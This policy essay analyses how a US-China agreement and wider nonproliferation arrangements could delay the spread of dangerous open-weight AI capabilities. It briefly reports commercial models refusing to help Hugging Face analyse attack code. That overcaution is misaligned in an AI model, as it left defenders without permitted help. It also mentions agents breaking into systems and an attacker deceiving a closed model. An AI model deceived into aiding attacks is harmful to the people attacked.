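Opponents of restriction also point to what legitimate users would lose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face first asked commercial American models to analyse the attack, but they refused to examine some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model (Hall, 2026, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student, told Hall that academics who study offensive capabilities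 find it much harder to get special access to closed models than researchers who work on defence.

Developers could fix part of this without publishing any weights, by giving verified investigators a version of their models that refuses fewer requests. That would help a well-known company like Hugging Face more than a small firm or a university abroad, which might wait weeks for approval during an attack.

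Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep malicious users from getting comparable models elsewhere, and he objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies. His doubt is well founded for a ban on American open releases, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. It applies less to a Chinese restriction, since the next-best publisher might be many months behind. China could therefore do more than the United States to delay open releases, but it would give up more of the influence its companies have gained by publishing.

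### Use

After a model has spread, a government can still punish the people who misuse it. Breaking into a network is a crime in most countries, whatever software the intruder used. Attackers also rely on hosting and cloud companies, and a government can require those on its territory to identify customers and act on signs of an attack.

Such duties usually do little to address ordinary misuse. The new American rule, for example, makes suppliers ask data centres who owns their customers, but not what those customers are doing. Data centres would need far more staff to ask every customer with a handful of chips about its purpose, and most of the answers would be innocent.

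A government also can't easily control the software that lets a model carry out attacks. Foerster thinks much of the danger lies in the tools and permissions around a model, and the ARTEX cases support her view. But banning one agent framework by name would have little effect, because attackers can switch to another.

Enforcing criminal law also depends on where the attacker is. The suspect in the South Korean bank thefts appears to be in China, where South Korean police can't make an arrest. If the attacker rents servers in another country, investigators may need that government's help as well, and records can disappear while they wait.

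## What an agreement between the United States and China alone could contain

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither commitment restricts which models the two countries' companies may train, sell or publish. An agreement that did could delay the spread of new capabilities, but only until another source supplied them.

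### What the two governments have agreed

The current talks go back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in the United States in September, alongside trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

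Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue at their Washington summit later that month and agreed to set up the incident channel. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it beside the Chinese State Council's version. The two governments' accounts differed only slightly in September, but they differed more after the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

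| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose, September | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |
| After Shenzhen | Spoken remarks, with no written account by the next day | A written account that promises more cooperation on AI |

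"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not.

A separate Chinese account of the September meeting, quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), adds that the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". This is the closest either government's text comes to containment, and it imposes no obligations.

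Bessent described a more ambitious agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That could eventually help with containment, since governments that test models the same way could more easily agree on which ones are too dangerous to publish. But exchanging methods doesn't commit either side to block a release.

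In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account also included a promise of an action plan for the wider relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the White House had not published its own account by 20 November.

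BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. This is a secondhand account, so the wording of his remark is uncertain. At the Asia-Pacific summit the same week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The most specific result from Shenzhen is the presidents' agreement, as described by Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In any case, the agreement would govern how the two armed forces use AI, not who else can get it.

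There is no public sign that the incident channel works yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks, but there seems to be no public report that it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

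### Why start with two countries

American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the leading models, so an agreement between their governments could cover most of the developers that first reach a dangerous capability. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump similarly described the United States and China as the only leading players.

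Both countries have banks, power grids and hospitals that a criminal group could attack. In the Brookings collection, Zheng Lefeng argues that this shared danger makes cooperation easier than in most military matters. The two countries would have to limit other people's access to the most dangerous capabilities, but not their own AI development.

States' use of cheap models for spying doesn't necessarily undermine this argument, because an agreement against publishing certain models would still let each government use them privately. A spy agency might even prefer that criminals and foreign rivals lack the same tools.

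A small group is also easier to manage. Two governments have one relationship in which each must trust or check the other, while ten have 45. The ten could reduce that number by creating a common inspection agency, but they would first have to agree on its powers.

### What the agreement might contain

In June 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper proposed in The Wire China that the United States and China work together on open-weight models. A technical working group would meet regularly to compare concerns and practices. If that went well, the two countries could develop shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and later set limits on dangerous capabilities in both open and closed models.

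Loke and Casper think open-weight models are a good place to start because anyone can download and test them. Neither the United States nor China would have to trust what the other's companies say about their models. Both governments also want open-weight models to succeed, and a disaster involving one model could turn the public against all of them.

Checking is easy, but outsiders can test a model only after its developer has published it, when nobody can take it back. Testing against a joint standard could show that a company had broken the rules and give its government a reason to stop the next release. To prevent the first violation, officials would need access to the model before publication, and the other country would have to trust their findings.

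In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a November 2026 opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the US-China AI dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could then enforce these duties on its own companies, without foreign inspectors.

The Brookings collection deals more directly with criminals and terrorists. Chan suggests common guidelines on what models should refuse to do in cyber, chemical and biological work, so that attackers can't switch to models from the less restrictive country. This would help most with closed models and hosted services, since people who run a model privately can remove its refusals.

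Chan also wants the two countries to share information about people who try to misuse models. The attacker who robbed the South Korean financial firms used models from several companies in both countries, and each company could see only part of the activity. If the companies had shared reports, investigators might have connected the parts sooner, though the reports would have covered only models that ran on a company's servers.

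Chan's remaining proposal is an emergency channel, which the two governments have now agreed to establish. He gives the example of a group that attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. A quick conversation could prevent retaliation against the wrong target, but it would not stop the original attack or help a third country, such as South Korea, that has no access to the channel.

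Qi Haotian favours starting with small steps on specific dangers and adding to them as trust grows. He also says that controls should not hold back lawful uses or poorer countries' development. A standard aimed at one dangerous ability would restrict both less than a ban on all large open-weight models.

### How much time the agreement would buy

Attackers need only one source of a capability, so their wait depends on the earliest one. Suppose a closed model first reaches a capability in month 0. Let each letter below stand for the month in which one source makes it available to someone else:

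- R: an American or Chinese company publishes a comparable model
- D: a developer in a third state publishes one
- I: the actor trains its own
- S: a stolen copy leaks to the public
- W: someone improves a model that is already public until it has the capability

Without an agreement, the actor gets the capability in month min(R, D, I, S, W), where "min" means the smallest number. An agreement that stops American and Chinese companies from publishing such models removes R. The extra delay is:

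delay = min(D, I, S, W) − min(R, D, I, S, W)

Suppose that without the agreement, a Chinese company would have published a model with the capability in month 4, and that a developer in a third state publishes one in month 16. The actor has $5 million, so by the earlier cost formula it could afford to train its own model in about month 31. If no stolen copy leaks and nobody improves an older model enough, the agreement delays the actor's access by 12 months, from month 4 to month 16. After that, it no longer protects anyone from that capability, even if both countries fully comply.

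The table shows how the gain changes when one assumption does.

| Change to the example | First available | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 16 | 12 months |
| A stolen copy leaks in month 10 | Month 10 | 6 months |
| Someone improves a public model enough by month 7 | Month 7 | 3 months |
| A public model already has the capability | Already available | None |
| Third-state developers don't publish either | Month 31 | 27 months |

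The agreement would therefore do nothing about the skills that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash already have. It could at most delay the spread of capabilities still confined to closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to complete AISI's hardest cyber range.

An extra year of delay could still make a large difference to cyber capability. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow nearly sixfold in a year. If public models stayed 16 months behind the frontier instead of 4, they could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as they otherwise would. This would last as long as the agreement held and the third-state developer stayed 16 months behind.

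The gain shrinks when several developers remain outside the agreement. Suppose three of them each publish at a random time between month 10 and month 22. On average, each publishes in month 16, but the first to publish does so in month 13. The expected delay therefore falls from 12 months with one outside developer to 9 with three.

Longer delays also leave more time for a leak. If the chance of a leak were 3% a month, an illustrative figure, it would be about 31% over 12 months and 56% over 27 months. The two governments would therefore need to protect unpublished weights as well as restrict releases, because theft could otherwise erase much of the time gained by bringing in more developers.

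The model leaves out paid access to closed models. An attacker who can deceive a closed model, as GTG-1002 did, doesn't need to wait for an open release, although the developer may notice and close the account. An agreement on open weights would work better if it also included Chan's common safeguards.

### Who would publish next

D, the date when a developer in a third country catches up, is the most important number in the example and one of the least certain. The measured lags are for Chinese models, so they don't show how far behind a French or South Korean model would be.

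Mistral AI is an obvious candidate. In December 2025, it published the weights of Mistral Large 3, which it said it had trained from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so at 40% efficiency such a cluster performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Mistral's cluster could do that in:

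2 × 10²⁵ / (1.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 6 months

If Mistral started in month 4, when the Chinese company would have published, it could finish this stage in about month 10. It would then need further training and testing, and it might not have data or methods as good as the Chinese developer's. Still, a shortage of chips alone wouldn't guarantee a year's delay.

Estimates of the delay based on money are longer. If training costs fell sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the original training budget would wait about 15 months to train an equally capable model. But developers in third states also learn from Chinese models and papers. If losing access to these slowed the fall in costs to threefold a year, the wait would be about 25 months.

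The agreement could also speed up developers outside it. Customers who had relied on Chinese weights would need another supplier, and governments might pay for one. If that tripled the developer's budget, the wait would fall from 15 months to about 8. D could therefore plausibly range from 8 to 25 months, and the delay gained from 4 to 21 months.

These figures show what Mistral had the resources to train rather than what its models can do. They also don't show whether Mistral has published the weights of Mistral Large 4, the successor to Mistral Large 3. If it has, independent testers could measure that model's lag directly.

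LG AI Research and Cohere have also published the weights of some of their models. The same reasoning applies to them, although the wait is longer for developers with smaller budgets.

Other developers start from somebody else's model. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a version of its SEA-LION model on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company ELYZA has also used Qwen as a base. This lets them adapt a model to local languages without paying for the most expensive stage of training. If foreign developers stopped releasing base models, these projects would have no newer ones to build on, whereas Mistral trains its own.

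| Type of developer | If American and Chinese releases stopped | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own base model, with a tenth of the leader's budget | Could continue | 15 months, or 25 if costs fell more slowly |
| Trains its own base model, with a hundredth of the budget | Could continue | 31 months, or 50 if costs fell more slowly |
| Adapts a Chinese base model | Would keep the last public base | At least as long as the next publisher's, unless further training is enough |

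The exception in the last row could matter a great deal. A skilled group elsewhere might greatly improve the last Chinese model published before an agreement without training a new base, as Z.ai said it did with GLM-5.2. But adapting a model to Malay or Japanese doesn't make it better at hacking, and most groups that do such work may lack both the experience and a reason to try.

### Whether the two countries would agree and keep to it

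The two governments are still trying to slow each other down. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing had already proposed export controls on AI. On 4 December, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain" (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). Trump had said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

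Rivals can still cooperate on a narrow problem. American and Chinese military officials held two sets of talks in November on preventing accidents and managing crises, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a planned memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. An agreement on AI releases could be harder to reach because it would affect profitable companies.

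The United States would give up relatively little by promising not to publish dangerous models, because many of its strongest models are already closed. China would give up more. Its companies have used open releases to win users and influence abroad, and Loke and Casper add that Beijing values open models as a way to reduce the effect of American chip controls. China might therefore want something in return for restricting them.

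Better access to chips would be an obvious offer, but the Trump administration has refused to sell anything more advanced than the H200. Chip access may also be giving the United States less bargaining power than before. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. But Bessent considers Chinese chips many years behind, so the offer could still be valuable for now.

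Each side would be tempted to break an agreement. If every other leading company held back, one that published its model could attract many users. The fear that the other country will do this first can push both to publish. A public release is at least easy to notice, so the other side could respond quickly by publishing its own model or withdrawing other benefits. The threat of such a response might discourage a government from breaking the agreement, but responding wouldn't undo the release.

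How hard compliance is to verify depends on what the agreement restricts. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, notes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make traditional arms control easier. This is a strong objection to limits on secret training or private use, but a weaker one to limits on publication, because a model has to be public to spread widely.

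A company could still cheat by passing its weights to a partner in a third state, or by letting them "leak" and blaming a thief. Governments could also disagree about whether a model is dangerous. CAISI and Epoch AI, for example, differed by two to three months on how far GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American models. If the agreement banned only models above a certain level, two tests conducted in good faith could give different answers about whether a model was legal. Agreeing on a set of tests in advance would reduce such disputes.

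War on the Rocks describes the dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of misunderstanding. They cannot be enforced, governments can easily abandon them, and they leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Negotiating can also become an end in itself.

Supporters can reply that such measures sometimes become more useful over time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1987 to create permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk. The centres' work expanded in 2013 to cover cyber incidents, and President Obama used the link between them in 2016 to warn Russia about election interference. An AI channel could similarly give officials regular contacts and a way to raise concerns about a particular model.

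It took 24 years for the hotline to lead to the nuclear centres, however, and another 26 for the centres' work to include cyber. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months. If the AI talks progress about as slowly as the Cold War measures did, many of the capabilities the two countries might want to restrict will be public before they agree on restrictions.

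## Whether other countries must be included, and on what terms

An agreement between the United States and China would hold back a capability only until a developer in another country published a comparable model. In the earlier example of an actor with $5 million, the delay grew from 12 months to 27 when developers in third states held back too. Third states also host many of the data centres where an attacker can rent chips, and their police have to make many of the arrests. An agreement meant to last more than a year or two therefore needs some third states to join, and few will do so without getting something in return.

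### Four models from weapons control

Governments have spent decades trying to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without giving up the power stations, factories and medicines that depend on the same materials. Four of their arrangements work in quite different ways.

| Arrangement | Members | What it controls | Checks on compliance | What non-suppliers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
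| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), with the Nuclear Suppliers Group | 191 parties to the treaty, nearly 50 countries in the group | Nuclear weapons, and the material and equipment for making them | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise that nuclear powers will pursue disarmament |
| Australia Group | About 40 countries and the European Union | Exports useful for chemical or biological weapons | Each member's own licensing system | Nothing specific |
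| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 countries | Biological weapons of any kind | No inspectors, only annual declarations that many members don't file | A promise of cooperation in peaceful biology |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Access by non-state actors to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Reports to a UN committee | Offers of technical help |

The NPT has the strongest inspections and probably the best record. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit the nonproliferation regime with holding the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. But inspectors concentrated on sites that governments declared, so they largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme, which was discovered in 1991. The IAEA then gained wider powers under the Additional Protocol, though only in countries that accept it. The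 suppliers' group also began in response to a failure, after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters then agreed on common rules.

The Australia Group is an informal group of exporting countries that started in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons partly from materials it bought legally abroad. Members keep a common list of sensitive goods. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, who consult that member before approving the same sale. The list has influenced non-members, including China, which adopted similar controls in 2002. But export controls do little to stop a group that buys what it needs at home. Japan was a founding member, yet the cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin there and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, according to Hendrycks, Schmidt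 and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons by purpose, so it covers any germ or toxin that has no peaceful justification, including those nobody had thought of when it took effect in 1975. Its main success is that almost every state has accepted the ban and none openly claims to have such weapons. Its worst failure was that the Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Negotiators tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

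The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, shortly after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology abroad. The resolution obliges every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the related materials on its territory. Most governments have since reported on their laws. However, the Islamic State later made and used mustard gas in parts of Syria and Iraq that no government controlled.

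### Which parts work for software

The IAEA's basic method is to count nuclear material, so that stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall. This doesn't work for model weights, because someone can steal a copy and leave the original in place. Counting does work for chips, which is why many proposals for AI agreements focus on them.

Allison and Herzog explain that nuclear inspectors monitor the production of material because the weapon itself can then be built in a small laboratory that is hard to find. Similarly, outsiders can detect the data centres that train the largest AI models, but not someone running a finished model on a few chips. But each new bomb needs more uranium, while everyone can use copies of the same published model.

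Export lists can cover software, but not once it has been published. CFG's *Double-edged tech* notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, and the equivalent European Union rules exempt software that is generally available to the public. Gomes compares open-weight models to strong encryption, which the United States tried to keep from spreading in the 1990s but couldn't, because people could copy the code.

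Australia Group members tell each other when they refuse an export, and companies that rent out chips or host models could usefully do the same with customers. If they shared their reasons for closing accounts, the next company an attacker tried would know why the last one had cut them off. The companies would need a way to correct mistakes, or one wrong report could shut an innocent customer out of every service.

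A ban based on purpose can also be applied to AI. Someone who uses an AI model to make a biological weapon breaks the same rules as someone who uses a textbook, so governments don't need a new treaty to make that illegal. The duties in Resolution 1540 are even easier to apply, because they concern people, companies and materials in each state's territory, whatever software is involved.

None of these arrangements was designed to work quickly. Allison and Herzog observe that nuclear monitoring has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so if AI monitoring improved the same way, the improvements would usually come after the models were public.

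### A red line for publication

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats rival states and terrorists as separate problems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to restrain each other through the threat of sabotage, since each could disable a rival's AI project that looked too dangerous. They don't expect that threat to deter terrorists, who are less predictable, so they propose nonproliferation against them instead.

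The proposal has no fixed list of members. It relies on the great powers' shared interest in keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, as when the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. Each government would do most of the work at home, and the measures cover three things:

- **Chips.** Sellers of high-end chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres and could use cameras that show signs of tampering. Chips could also check their own location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down in the wrong country.
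- **Weights.** Companies would protect them against well-resourced terrorists and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues think that full protection against the best state spies could take years and drive away foreign researchers.
- **Access.** Companies would verify customers who want sensitive capabilities, and governments would test the safeguards.

Other countries' participation matters most for a red line on publication, under which governments would agree not to allow the release of model weights above a certain level of capability, such as that of an expert virologist. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets no minimum training compute for the red line, so the rule could in principle cover a small model that runs on a gaming graphics card.

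It is hard to decide when a model counts as an expert virologist. Open-weight models have already reached that level on written tests, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves wrote in March 2025 that some systems beat experts on numerous virology tests. If the threshold is the ability to guide a beginner through the laboratory work, there is too little evidence to say whether any model has reached it. Negotiators would have to choose a test, and a ban based on a written one would come too late. The proposal also sets no equivalent threshold for hacking, where attackers already use cheap models.

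The chip measures apply to high-end data-centre chips, so they wouldn't cover more modest hardware, such as a gaming card or the old V100s that Puri found on eBay. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution. They see it as a way to give governments time to make society more resilient, so their proposal is closer to delay than to prevention.

### A cap on training

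The other proposal is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), sets out a full draft treaty. Its main aim is to stop anyone from building an AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades. Reducing misuse by criminals and terrorists would be a side benefit.

Any state could join the treaty. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members and would make every decision unanimously. A technical body would run inspections and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either the United States or China.

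The limits depend mainly on training compute. A run of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could do smaller runs freely. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations. The table applies these limits to models and experiments from earlier sections.

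| Activity | Operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring filtered knowledge to a model with 6.9 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | Free |
| Training AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | Free |
| Training Evo 1 | 1.3 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Training the largest version of Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without an exemption |
| Training Beam (main stage) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without an exemption |

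The figure in the top row comes from O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, which used about 300 million tokens:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about one eight-hundredth of the amount that would need approval. The draft would therefore stop a company from training the next Beam, but it would not stop a skilled person from restoring dangerous knowledge to a small model. It could still block larger improvements to public models. For example, it would have forbidden Z.ai from turning GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 if that took more than 10²³ operations.

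The draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory, would have to be in a declared facility under constant monitoring. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest model that fits in that much memory has:

1,280 billion × 8 / 4 = 2.56 trillion parameters

Nearly every open-weight model would fit on a cluster that nobody has to declare, though Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is slightly too big. Even in a monitored facility, running an existing model would be legal, because the inspectors would be looking for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using weights that are already public.

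A cap on compute also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years. At sixfold a year, it would take 2.6 years. People could then train the model without permission. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable, and governments would check on the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. Countries with their own universities and AI companies would probably find this the hardest part to accept.

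To check compliance, the technical body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. It would borrow methods from the IAEA, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses about 1,400 cameras. Members could request surprise inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country. But every member of the Executive Council would have to consent to each inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself or a friendly country. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and letting both countries use their own intelligence services.

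States outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If a country or group seemed to be building a superintelligence, members could use sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

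Both proposals rely on finding nearly all the chips. Gomes reports that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. If all the smuggled chips had been H100s at that price, there would have been about 5,000. A large training run needs thousands of chips, but eighteen are enough to hold Kimi K3. If tracking missed 1% of a shipment of 5,000, someone could have 50 chips, which is enough to run it.

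### What other countries want and can offer

Most countries cannot train a leading model and don't want to depend entirely on those that can. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. The United States and China together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes argues that a downloaded model may be the only practical way for a country without the hardware to have an AI system it controls.

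Even rich countries build on foreign models. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, received money from the Japanese government's AI programme but turned out to be based on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A government that relies on foreign open models has reason to oppose a ban on releasing them. It also has reason to distrust promises of access to closed models, because an American order cut off foreign users of Fable 5 overnight in June 2026.

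Gomes thinks restrictions without a good alternative would push people towards smuggled chips, unapproved tools and hosts with little oversight. He would leave models open and put the controls in the chips. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in periodically with an authority. Chips that failed to check in would lose some functions. Regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, could run the checks, so that poorer countries would help govern the system as well as follow its rules.

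This answers the political objection better than the practical one. Chips already in use would keep working for years without the new features, and a record of large training runs does not cover people running small models. Gomes also acknowledges that a chip another country can switch off creates a new kind of dependence, and he would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

Third states have more to bargain with than their lack of leading models suggests. Their greatest leverage is over chip production. Scher and colleagues note that one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of those chips. Japan and the Netherlands joined the American restrictions on chip-making equipment in 2023, which made those restrictions much harder to avoid.

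Countries with data centres can offer inspections and customer checks. If the count of 30 countries is still roughly right, a rule on rented AI chips would need the cooperation of about 30 governments rather than 190. The count leaves out private data centres, so the true figure is higher, but still far below 190.

Governments can set conditions for selling in large markets. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it gives the model's developer extra duties. The largest Chinese training runs exceed that level, although Beam is below it. The EU could use such rules to require tests before a release, but it couldn't stop a company that does no business there from publishing a model that Europeans then download.

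In return, these countries would probably want a bargain like the NPT's, in which states that give up the bomb get help with nuclear power. One possible offer is computing for hospitals, universities and security teams. A cluster of 64 H100s, the smallest Moonshot AI recommends for serving Kimi K3 commercially, costs about $2.2 million a year at $4 an hour per chip. Providing one to each of 100 countries would cost about $224 million a year before staff, less than half of the $500 million assumed earlier for training one frontier model. A guarantee that nobody would cut off access without notice would cost little, but Washington and Beijing might find it harder to give because they would lose a means of pressure.

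### The groupings now forming

So far, countries are mostly joining groups led by one side or the other. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had first proposed a year earlier (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan are among the Asian founders.

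Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says WAICO will promote cooperation and global governance and help make AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are broad, and the article mentions no limits on what members may build or publish. WAICO could become a way to distribute Chinese models, and Homeland Security Newswire points out that an institution that can distribute a resource can also ration it. For instance, if China's draft export rules take effect, Beijing could give WAICO members easier access to restricted models. That would reward membership, but it would help containment only if members also agreed to control what they received.

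The American-led counterpart is Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 as an effort to secure the supply chains behind AI. VOA reports that its November 2026 declaration covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure such as ports, power and computer networks. The signatories are the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security.

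The promise could help containment a little. Better protection against theft would make a leak of closed weights less likely, and cooperation from Singapore matters for tracking chips. But nobody has to steal or smuggle a model that its developer publishes, so the promise doesn't affect the main way capabilities spread. Much of the concern about diverted chips is about Malaysia, which hasn't signed, and neither have the Netherlands and Taiwan. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by objecting to closed and exclusive groups.

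None of the WAICO founders named in these reports signed the Pax Silica declaration. The two groups therefore do more to sort countries by supplier than to restrict dangerous capabilities. This could make containment harder, because a customer refused by one side could turn to the other. The Australia Group's consultations are meant to prevent this kind of switching. But the division is far from complete, since Japan and Singapore both signed the American declaration while relying on Chinese models for some of their national AI projects.

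The United Nations is the obvious place for both sides to meet. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first full session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue is open to all member states, but it is a forum for exchanging views and excludes military uses. It can't forbid the release of a model or inspect a data centre. President Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes the dialogue unlikely to gain such powers while he is in office.

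### Three ways to bring other countries in

The fastest way to start is probably with an agreement between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with the NPT, submitting matching drafts in 1967 and then negotiating with other countries. Washington and Beijing could agree on a limit for open releases and offer chips or model access to countries that adopted it. Scher and colleagues think the two countries' influence would bring in nearly all the others. If the others stayed out, they expect the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years, near the upper end of the 8 to 25 months estimated earlier.

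Other governments may resent rules they didn't write. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived a similar inequality, but its members also got a seat in the International Atomic Energy Agency and a promise of disarmament. An AI treaty run by two countries with vetoes offers much less.

A suppliers' club would include every government whose companies could publish a model at the level of concern. At present the United States, China, France, South Korea and Canada might be enough. That would mean managing ten bilateral relationships instead of one, which is still practical. China's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that it can work with Western countries in such a club, although it has stayed out of the Australia Group.

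The club would have to keep growing, because falling costs bring a given model within reach of smaller developers, and there are many more of them. It would need to recruit their governments before those developers reached the limit. For any one capability, this probably becomes too difficult after a few years, which is Toner's objection to permanent nonproliferation.

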